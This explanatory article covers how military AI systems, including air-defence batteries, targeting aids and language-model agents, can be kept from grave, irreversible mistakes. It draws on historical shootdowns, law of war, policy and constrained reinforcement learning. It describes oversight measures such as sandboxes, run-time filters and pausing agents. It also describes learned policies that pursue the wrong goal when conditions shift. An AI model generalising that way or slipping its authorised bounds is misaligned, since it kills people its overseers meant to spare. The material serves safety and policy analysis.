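# Keeping military AI systems from taking high-regret actions

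## What a high-regret action is and which military systems can take one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, to recommend targets and, in some weapons, to decide when to fire. Most mistakes waste time or money, but a few kill people the system was meant to protect. Some of the best-known cases come from air defence. In 1991 a battery of the Patriot, an American system of radars and missile launchers, failed to intercept an incoming Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia because of a software error in its timing system, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites both failures among the incidents that led to decades of investment in testing military software.

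Engineers wrote those Patriots' rules by hand. Armed forces are now giving similar work to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Whoever configures one has to make sure that it never shoots down an aircraft like the Tornado but still stops a missile like the Scud, so setting it never to fire is not a solution.

Shooting down the Tornado was a high-regret action, one whose harm is grave and irreversible, so that a single occurrence outweighs many successes. Grave harm usually means deaths or a wider war. Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how far events have gone. An analyst can delete a wrong entry from a target list until somebody fires on it. Engineers also can't rely on trial and error to prevent high-regret actions, as they do to improve spam filters and most other software. The first failure is already the event they had to prevent,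 so they need evidence of safety before anyone has seen the system go wrong.

The same description fits the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems and their operators, examines all three alongside the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

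### What the AI Forge programme asks for

The term "high-regret" is informal. It does not appear in DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 report on the problems that American defence and intelligence agencies want researchers to solve; the nearest term there is "high-stakes". DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, produced the report with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drawing on a workshop with eight AI companies and with AI officers from more than fifteen agencies. According to the launch notice, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), public money is needed because industry neglects many of these problems, as they have no immediate commercial application.

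Four of the report's fifteen challenges directly concern high-regret actions. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. It wants sandboxes, which are enclosures that put verifiable limits on what an AI agent may do, but concedes that checking every action beforehand may take too long, so perhaps only high-stakes actions should wait for approval. It also wants mechanisms that can correct or pause an agent in the middle of an operation, quickly and on partial information. Finally, it wants tests that estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures" as well as average performance, since results on today's benchmarks do not credibly predict what an agent will do in the field. The report is an invitation to universities, so these requests also suggest that its sponsors do not think anyone can meet them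 yet.

DARPA revises the list every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme's website, outlines the second edition, which has nine challenges and adds an area called assurance, on how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The first challenge under "AI Control" is now "Enforce Authorized Bounds", and the guiding question for that group is whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents as mission objectives change". A ban on high-regret actions requires something close to this, a limit that stays fixed when the mission changes. The projects are small for problems of this size. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each runs for twelve months, and the first cycle capped a project's budget at $1.5 million.

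The goal predates the programme. At a CSIS think-tank event in March 2024, Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's information office, described it as "AI that we can bet our lives on", without that being a foolish bet (transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024).

Researchers working on these problems will also see "regret" used in two technical senses. In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much better the outcome of the best available option would have been, given how things turned out. In learning theory, cumulative regret is the total reward that the best policy (the best rule for choosing what to do in each situation) would have earned, minus the total that the learner earned.

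Neither quantity distinguishes a disaster from a nuisance unless the designer assigns the disaster a proportionately larger loss. Suppose an air-defense battery earns one point for each correct decision. One error in 100,000 decisions then leaves a cumulative regret of one point, whether the battery missed a drone or destroyed an airliner. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a mathematical post on the forum LessWrong, is closer to the military sense because it treats a catastrophe as a permanent loss of value.

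### Weapons, advisers and agents

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which uses the military as its case study, objects that most criticism of "AI" groups together many types of system with different tasks and limitations. For high-regret actions, the most important difference among these systems is how directly their output can lead to a weapon being fired.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines it in much the same way, and keeps it apart from software that only advises. Such weapons are old. The history in CNAS (2021) begins with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that from May 1943 homed in on the sound of German submarines. Air defence followed, after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Today the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems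 can all, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, as ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

Newer AI systems also now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step. Turek guessed in 2024 that flying suits early experiments because physics constrains it so tightly, and because no child runs out in front of a fighter jet. Physical limits on how sharply an aircraft can turn help with manoeuvre, but they help much less with identifying who is inside.

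A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action, while a person makes the formal decision. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The underlying project began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video faster than analysts could. Such a system cannot fire, but it can bring about a high-regret action if the person who approves its recommendation lacks the time or means to see that it is wrong. Turek similarly said at the CSIS event that the language tools of 2024 could help with summaries and paperwork, but that advising on whether to take a life was a much graver task, even with a person left to decide.

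The third kind is the language-model agent. A large language model produces text by predicting the next word. An agent uses one to plan several steps and carry them out with little human intervention. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists running code, browsing the web and managing files among the tools agents can use.

One model can serve in more than one of these roles. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, in which one strike hit a school in Minab. A model that proposes targets to an officer is decision support. If the officer's superiors let it send orders to a launcher, the same model becomes an agent and, arguably, part of an autonomous weapon.

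### Rules and training

Older air defence systems run on if-then rules. A rule might mark a track as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed and does not answer an identification signal. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. These rules did not prevent the loss of the Tornado but, as ARI argues, their advantage is that investigators can later follow the logic that led to the accident.

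Engineers can't write rules for detecting a target when nobody can specify what the sensor should look for. No engineer can list the pixel values that make up a camouflaged truck, for example. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that engineers turn to machine learning in these cases. Militaries want it because software that could once follow only missiles and jets in an empty sky can now pick out hidden vehicles and people on the ground.

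An engineer builds a learned system from a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a set of examples. Each example pairs an input *x*, such as the pixels of an image, with the right output *y*, such as 1 for "aircraft" and 0 for "no aircraft". Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the examples as closely as possible. The trained function is called a model. A model that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier, and it in effect computes *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each category given the input. A classifier might assign a probability of 0.97 that a tracked aircraft is hostile, based on patterns in its training examples and without anyone having checked who is flying the aircraft.

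Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a simple example. They fit a curve through eleven slightly inaccurate points from the parabola *y* = *x*². The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but drifts away from it in a wide gap between two neighbouring points. It still gives a value for every *x* in that gap, with no indication that the value is a guess. A deep neural network, the many-layered and very flexible kind of function behind most current AI, could zigzag wildly across the same gap.

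In military use, this problem takes the form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. It can give wrong answers with high confidence, and the operator may have no way to notice in time.

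A classifier only attaches labels. The part of the system that acts has a policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does, such as firing on one track and holding fire on another. Engineers can write a policy as rules or obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that the designers set higher for better outcomes. Training strengthens the behaviour that earned more reward, so the designers choose the reward but do not directly choose the resulting policy.

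CNAS describes an agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent still went to the right-hand edge. An air-defence policy could fail in the same way if every friendly aircraft in training returned along one corridor. A policy that had learned to spare any aircraft in that corridor would look exactly like one that had learned to spare friendly aircraft, but it could fire on a damaged friendly aircraft returning by another route. Greater capability would not fix this, because a system that has learned to target the wrong things may only get better at finding them.

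*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) finds that existing treaties, principles and deployment norms do not distinguish AI-powered weapons from conventional autonomous ones.

### A battery with 100,000 tracks

A hypothetical air-defence battery illustrates how strict a standard "never" is. The battery guards a city and its airfield through a long campaign. Its radar follows 100,000 tracks, each a series of radar returns that the software attributes to one aircraft. Of these tracks, 200 are hostile and 99,800 are friendly or civilian. For each one, the battery can fire, hold fire or pass the case to a person.

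Firing on any of the 99,800 is a wrongful engagement, an attack on someone or something the system was required to spare. Holding fire is the battery's safe fallback, the action it takes when it isn't allowed to do what it proposed. This spares the aircraft overhead but can endanger the people below, because a hostile aircraft or missile that gets through can do as much harm as the Scud did at Dhahran.

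The battery could be any of the three kinds of system, and the 100,000 tracks would be the same in each case. As an autonomous weapon, it launches when its policy selects "fire". As decision support, it shows a recommendation on an operator's screen. As a language-model agent, it might read the track data, query a database of flight plans, and draft or send the order to engage.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here. A battery that never fires is right about 99.8% of the tracks and lets all 200 attackers through. A more useful figure is the probability that a single decision is safe, meaning that it does not lead to a wrongful engagement. Suppose this is 0.9999, or one wrongful engagement in 10,000 decisions, and suppose that errors are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. The chance of getting through two decisions safely is 0.9999 × 0.9999. For the whole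 campaign it is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. On average the battery would make ten wrongful engagements. (Strictly, only the 99,800 tracks that are not hostile can produce one, which barely changes the result.) For a 99% chance of a campaign with none, the error rate would have to fall to about one in ten million decisions, a thousand times lower.

The same arithmetic applies in civilian work, with much smaller numbers. Stadelmann and colleagues consider an inspection system that judges about 95% of individual images correctly and needs up to 30 images to cover one large item. For an item that needs all 30, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%, but a factory can inspect the item again.

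The weakest assumption in the calculation is that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because one unfamiliar type of airliner or one faulty transponder can mislead the same model repeatedly. If the error rate per decision stays the same, the average is still ten, but nine campaigns in ten might have no wrongful engagements and the tenth a hundred, unless someone switched the battery off first. Testers would miss the problem if they observed only the campaigns without errors.

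## Writing down what the system must never do

A soldier can understand the order "never shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft", but a computer can't check it. The battery's software receives radar returns, radio replies, a map and the time of day, none of which measures whether an aircraft is civilian. Somebody has to restate the order in terms of those data before anyone can train the system to obey it or count its failures.

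### From a harm to a condition

The work has five steps:

1. List the harms in concrete terms, such as "people die aboard an airliner".
2. Trace each harm back to every action of the system that could cause it.
3. For each action, write a condition that a computer can evaluate as true or false before the action happens.
4. Name the data behind the condition, who keeps them up to date, and how old they may be.
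5. Name the safe fallback for when the condition rules the action out.

Step two has to cover more than the launch command, which is the obvious action to restrict. The battery could cause the same deaths by labelling a track hostile on a shared network, so that a neighbouring battery fires, or by failing to destroy its own missile in flight once the target turns out to be an airliner. Each of these needs its own condition.

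Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, describe a similar method for AI agents in elderly care and driving. Designers meet in workshops and ask how the system could do its job and still fail ethically or safely. For each answer they write down the context, the action, its outcome, a feasible alternative and its better outcome. This template would suit a military system well, because it makes designers name an alternative for every harm. The paper also proposes handing control to a person when an index passes a set value. That trigger would not transfer, because the index depends on how often the user ignores or refuses the agent's prompts, and an air-defence battery gets no such feedback from aircraft overhead.

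### Working through the airliner case

To write down the rule "do not shoot down a civilian aircraft", an engineer might start with four conditions and forbid a launch if any of them is true. The system would then hold fire and pass the track to an operator.

| Hold fire if the track... | Data needed | Aircraft it fails to protect | Attackers it protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is inside a published air corridor | corridor map, radar position | an airliner avoiding a storm | a cruise missile following the corridor |
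| returns a civil transponder code that matches a flight plan | transponder receiver, flight-plan database | an airliner with a dead transponder, or one missing from the database | an aircraft copying an airliner's code |
| returns a valid friend-or-foe reply | encrypted interrogator, current keys | every airliner, since airliners do not carry the keys, and any friendly jet with faulty equipment | few, unless the enemy obtains the keys |
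| has the speed and course of an airliner | radar history | an airliner in a steep emergency descent | a slow drone or transport aircraft |

The loss of the Tornado in 2003 involved two of these gaps. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the jet's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's software also had broad criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radars, and the Tornado's descent towards its base met those criteria.

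Using several conditions helps, but by less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 99,800 non-hostile tracks are civilian, and that the corridor condition misses one in 20 of them, the transponder condition one in 200 and the speed-and-course condition one in 10. If the misses were independent, all three conditions would miss one track in 40,000, or about two or three in the campaign. But an electrical fault can disable an airliner's transponder and also make its pilot leave the corridor and descend fast. If half of the transponder failures happened in emergencies like this, all three conditions would miss about 250 civilian aircraft. Whether the battery fired on them would then depend only on its classifier.

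The system also needs a rule for missing data, such as when an aircraft doesn't reply to an identification request. Hostile aircraft don't usually reply, so a battery that held fire whenever a reply was missing would spare most of its 200 attackers, even though holding fire seems to be the cautious choice. But if a missing reply were enough to permit firing, the battery could fire on an airliner with a dead transponder.

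A hard constraint is a condition that every action must meet, whatever would be gained by breaking it. "Never launch at a track that returns a valid civil code" can be a hard constraint, because ordinary software can compare the codes before each launch. Software can't enforce "Never shoot down a civilian aircraft" in the same way, because the data may not show whether an aircraft is civilian. The battery could obey the rule about codes on all 100,000 tracks and still destroy an airliner that returned no valid code. Anyone told that a system "never" attacks civilians should therefore ask which of these two kinds of statement the supplier has tested.

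### What data can settle, and what needs judgment

Some prohibitions are easy to turn into conditions. A no-fire zone can be written as a shape on a map, and a time window as a comparison with a clock. A no-strike list is a database of places, with their coordinates, that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. American forces keep it separate from the restricted target list, which covers lawful targets they may attack only under particular limits.

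Checks like these are worth automating because people under pressure skip them. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list and then matched the hospital to a spoken description of a different building. A computer that compared the aim point with the list would have caught the mistake.

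Checking targets against a no-strike list would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people. American planners believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but their databases still showed its old address, so a check of the aim point found no problem. Press reports also blame outdated data for the 2026 strike at Minab. Engineers can prove that the software always consults the list, but this does not show that the list is correct, so the procedure asks who keeps the data current.

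Other prohibitions come from the law of war and require judgment to apply. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out three duties for those who plan or carry out attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

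Engineers can compute parts of this. For a battery above a city, they can estimate where the wreckage of a drone will fall and how many people live there. But if they expect four deaths on the ground, they cannot calculate whether four is excessive for stopping one reconnaissance drone. The protocol gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and lawyers expect a commander to decide case by case.

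The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but an enemy can fake the white flags, raised hands, dropped weapons or words that people use to express it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position is probably doing so, while one who works in an ammunition factory is not, but on camera, both may look like people moving crates.

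When a prohibition depends on judgment like this, the engineer's best option is often to keep the system out of situations that require it. A battery that is allowed to fire by itself only at ballistic missiles never has to recognise a surrendering crew, because ballistic missiles have no crew. It would still have to account for debris, and a person would have to decide whether to fire at any crewed aircraft.

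### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put the laws of war into software is the "ethical governor", which Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist Ronald Arkin described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between a robot's weapons and the part of the robot that proposes actions, so engineers would now call it a run-time filter.

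By default the robot has no permission to fire. When it proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements of fact, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is inside a cemetery". It then compares these with two sets of stored rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's standing orders on when it may fire. Obligations come from the mission, such as an order to engage a certain kind of target in a certain area. The attack can go ahead only if

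it breaks no prohibition, *and* at least one obligation requires it.

The second half blocks any attack that nobody ordered, even if nobody thought to prohibit it. If an attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aim points and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target without more harm to civilians than the target's importance allows. If it finds none, the robot holds fire. A separate component, the "responsibility advisor", records who authorised the mission and who overrode a refusal.

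Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real 2006 incident in Afghanistan, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. Arkin argued that such a robot, even if imperfect, could follow the law more reliably than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to save itself.

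Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, replied that the hard part is identifying people before the governor applies its rules. Robots can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, and the law mostly defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to encode. This objection seems right, and machine learning has only partly answered it. A modern classifier can label someone a combatant, which nothing in 2009 could do, but it might give that label a probability of 0.97, and the governor's logic would then treat it as true. The cemetery was also a convenient test, since a map can supply its boundaries. Arkin's design is sound for prohibitions of that kind, and its rule that nothing may happen without a positive order is worth copying. The proportionality step is weaker, because somebody has to enter beforehand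 how much civilian harm each target is worth, so the governor is only applying a person's moral judgment.

### Absolute, conditional and budgeted prohibitions

An absolute prohibition has no exceptions. The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved one in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text would categorically bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany's Constitutional Court also took an absolute position in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people aboard.

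A conditional prohibition has written exceptions, for example "never launch into the corridor unless the air-defence commander has closed it to civil traffic". It is still a hard constraint, since every launch has to meet it. It is most likely to fail at the exception, because anyone who sets the "closed" flag by mistake removes the protection from every aircraft in the corridor.

A budgeted prohibition tolerates a harm up to some limit. It is a soft constraint, meaning a penalty or average limit that a system may exceed on some occasions if the gain is large enough. Arkin's design included one, a running total he called guilt, which rose whenever an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted. As the total grew, the robot lost the use of more of its weapons. Such a budget takes effect too late to prevent a high-regret action, because the first overrun may already be the shooting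 down of an airliner.

A budget can also limit a probability in advance, and this kind of budget is hard to avoid. A sensible specification for the battery could forbid launches at any track with a valid civil code or into an open corridor, and require the chance of shooting down any friendly or civilian aircraft in the campaign to stay below 1%. Many officials would dislike signing a document that allows a 1% chance of destroying an airliner. But if the specification omits the number, the risk remains and nobody has decided how large it may be.

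### When holding fire is the disaster

A battery that does nothing obeys every prohibition on firing but protects nobody. Within fourteen months in the Persian Gulf, one American warship failed to fire in its own defense and another fired when it should not have.

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS *Stark*. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and Iraqi aircraft had flown near American ships before without attacking them. The crew tracked the jet and radioed it, but did not fire. The jet fired two Exocet missiles, which hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun, which could have fired at the missiles automatically, was on standby. Afterwards the Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

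On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

We can test the four conditions from the table on Flight 655 using the Navy's investigation. The aircraft was inside its air corridor and was transmitting a civil code. The ship's own recordings showed it climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, although crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator reported a military reply, but it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A program that applied the conditions to the recorded data would have blocked the launch, so crude rules would have done better than trained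 people in this case.

The same rules would not have helped the *Stark*. The Iraqi jet was not posing as an airliner, so no prohibition on shooting down civilian aircraft kept the crew from firing. The crew held fire by default, which was the wrong choice. The battery's engineers therefore need a safe fallback that does more than hold fire. It might alert an operator at once, warn the aircraft by radio, sound the shelter alarm and keep a missile ready in case the track does something that only an attacker would do.

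### Who sets the acceptable trade

The choice between the two kinds of error can be written as a number. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *L*₁ the loss from shooting down an innocent aircraft and *L*₂ the loss from letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*₁ and holding fire one of *pL*₂, so firing has the lower expected loss only when

*p* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

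If a wrongful engagement counts as 99 times worse than a missed attacker, the battery should fire only when the probability *p* that the track is an attacker is above 0.99. At a probability of 0.97, it should fire only if a wrongful engagement counts as less than about 32 times worse. The formula assumes that *p* is accurate, which is hard for a classifier to achieve, and it turns the prohibition into a soft constraint. It is most useful for tracks that the hard constraints already allow the battery to engage.

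Engineers cannot find the right ratio by experiment. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, makes this point about risk attitudes, or how much extra weight a decision-maker gives to large losses. There is no correct risk attitude, so the system's has to match that of the person responsible, who therefore needs to be able to see and change it. In one of the examples, a combat drone might destroy an innocent target or lose a real one through excess caution, and the commander may not know which error its designers were more willing to accept.

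Armed forces have written such numbers down before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, as Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that July. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. The threshold prevented little, but it established who had accepted the expected deaths. A learned system needs at least as clear a record: the ratio or budget, the officer who set it, the dates and places it covers, and the version of the software that used it. Without one, the system uses whatever trade-off the developers chose as the default.

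The US government and Anthropic have been fighting over who sets these limits. According to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI vendors in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. So a military customer probably can't rely on a vendor's built-in refusals and has to write its own prohibitions.

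### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows these weapons, although many people believe it bans them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intends. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator before continuing, which amounts to a safe fallback. Developers must test systems realistically, against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

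For someone writing prohibitions, the directive's omissions matter more. It lists no forbidden targets beyond those the law of war already protects, and it sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and that it does not mean never firing. It does not define "acceptable". The directive does tell the Pentagon's research chief to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also asks for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For the AI, it asks for testable requirements that implement ethical principles such as "reliable" and "governable", so the least predictable component has the vaguest specification. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* likewise criticises most frameworks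 in this field for stating principles without concrete mechanisms and metrics.

The definition of an unintended engagement also has a gap. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". In Belgrade the bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, so on a literal reading that attack might not count. A prohibition on wrongful engagements should be based on what the target is, regardless of what anyone believed it was.

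The invented battery might also avoid the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets. An airfield battery fits that description fairly well. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, though AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* notes that the Pentagon must now report waivers of the directive to Congress. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, including much decision-support software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

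The directive's wording may already have changed, so anyone configuring a system now should check whether the 2023 version still applies. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

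### The Senate bills and the UN decision

Senator Adam Schiff's bill S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closer to a specification. It would limit a system to a designated set of targets, as well as limiting time and area, and the system could not widen any of these limits without explicit human authorisation. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications could not select and engage new targets by itself. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and the system would record target data, decision logic and operators' actions. Software can check or log all of these conditions.

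The bill would also end the battery's exemption. If the battery can fire into an area with a dense population or essential civilian infrastructure, officials would first have to certify that it can tell military targets from civilian ones in cluttered surroundings.

Other parts of the bill are much harder to encode. A commander would have to review any action "likely to result in unintended engagement" before the system took it, but a system that could recognise such actions reliably would already have solved most of the problem. The same clause requires review before actions that break the law, where one would expect a flat ban. (A later section does prohibit unlawful uses of AI.)

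S.4697 also has weaker prospects than the Senate committee's version, which, according to Liang, mostly follows a rival bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's version would put the directive's review process into law, require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon, and as of the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's language would survive.

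International rules are further off. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). On 21 November they did agree to start developing rules, but left open whether those rules will bind anyone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the decision's weak wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that experts have two years to draw up a text. Until at least late 2028, then, whoever configures the battery will have to derive its prohibitions from the existing law of war, national policy and the commander's orders.

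## Training a system to respect a prohibition

Written conditions protect only the aircraft that ordinary software can recognise. An airliner that has lost its transponder and left its corridor may not be covered by any of them, and whether the battery fires then depends on its learned policy. Engineers therefore want to train the policy to avoid wrongful engagements. Reinforcement learning offers several ways to do this, from a simple penalty to a constraint on every step. The stricter methods give stronger guarantees, but only under assumptions that are hard to meet in air defence.

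### Penalties

The simplest method is to subtract points for violations. Suppose the battery earns a reward of 1 for stopping a hostile aircraft, 0 for holding fire and −*P* for a wrongful engagement. By the earlier formula, with a missed attacker counted as a loss of 1, the battery should fire only when the probability that the track is hostile is above *P*/(1 + *P*), which is 0.999 for a penalty of 1,000. So a penalty sets how confident the policy has to be before it fires, but doesn't forbid anything.

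The penalty also has to be larger than one might guess. If the battery fires on 150 tracks in a campaign, and each has a 0.1% chance of being innocent, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.15, or about one every seven campaigns. Reducing that to 0.01, to match the 1% limit in the earlier specification, requires a penalty of about 15,000.

All of this assumes that the policy's confidence is accurate. If only 95% of the tracks it rates as hostile with probability 0.999 really are hostile, then on average 7.5 of the 150 aircraft it fires on are friendly or civilian. With a penalty of 1,000, its total reward is 142.5 − 7,500, or about −7,360, which is worse than if it had never fired. Raising the penalty to a million moves the threshold to 0.999999, but a neural network can be that confident that an airliner of a type it has never seen is hostile. Calibration, the match between predicted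 probability and actual frequency, therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

A reinforcement learner doesn't calculate this threshold. It learns a policy by trial and error, and a modest change in the penalty can change its behaviour abruptly. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tests of safe learning built on the engine of the video game Doom. In one, Detonator's Dilemma, an agent shoots explosive barrels while neutral characters wander about, and it incurs a cost for hurting them or itself. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent blew up about 18 barrels per one-minute episode at a cost of 6.4. With a weight of 2, it blew up fewer than one, at a cost of 0.2. In another test, where the agent fires rockets at enemies near neutral characters, more than eight neutral characters still died per episode with a weight of 2. The weight that made one agent almost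 useless left the other dangerous, so engineers can't choose one weight and reuse it for every task.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual alternative is to set a limit on violations and let the training algorithm find the penalty. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the action taken. A *constrained* one counts costs separately from rewards. If *J*ᵣ(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and *J*꜀(π) its expected total cost, the aim is to

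maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the cost budget. For the battery, each wrongful engagement could cost 1, with a budget of 0.01 per campaign.

Most methods solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty that changes during training. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on the combined score *J*ᵣ(π) − λ(*J*꜀(π) − *d*). Then it updates the penalty:

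λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*꜀(π) − *d*)),

where η is a small step size. When the policy exceeds its budget the penalty rises, and when it is under budget the penalty falls.

Training is prone to swings when the penalty for violations is adjusted in response to the policy's behaviour. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact best response to any fixed policy is no penalty if the average cost is just under budget and the maximum penalty if it is just over. Practical algorithms adjust the penalty in small steps instead, but they can still oscillate because the policy and the penalty keep changing in response to each other. Yu and colleagues propose replacing the jump with a smooth response, which can start to penalise a policy before it goes over budget.

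Even without swings, the budget limits only an average across campaigns. A budget of 0.01 allows the system to wrongly engage one airliner in every 100 campaigns, or 100 airliners in one campaign out of 10,000. It still gives some protection. Every wrongful engagement counts as at least 1, so the chance of any occurring in a campaign can't exceed the average, and a policy that truly met this budget would have at most a 1% chance of a wrongful engagement per campaign.

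It is hard to know whether a policy meets its budget for wrongful engagements. If the algorithm runs ten simulated campaigns between updates and the policy is exactly on budget, about nine batches in ten will contain no wrongful engagement. The algorithm will lower the penalty after each of these batches, making the policy steadily less cautious until a wrongful engagement occurs.

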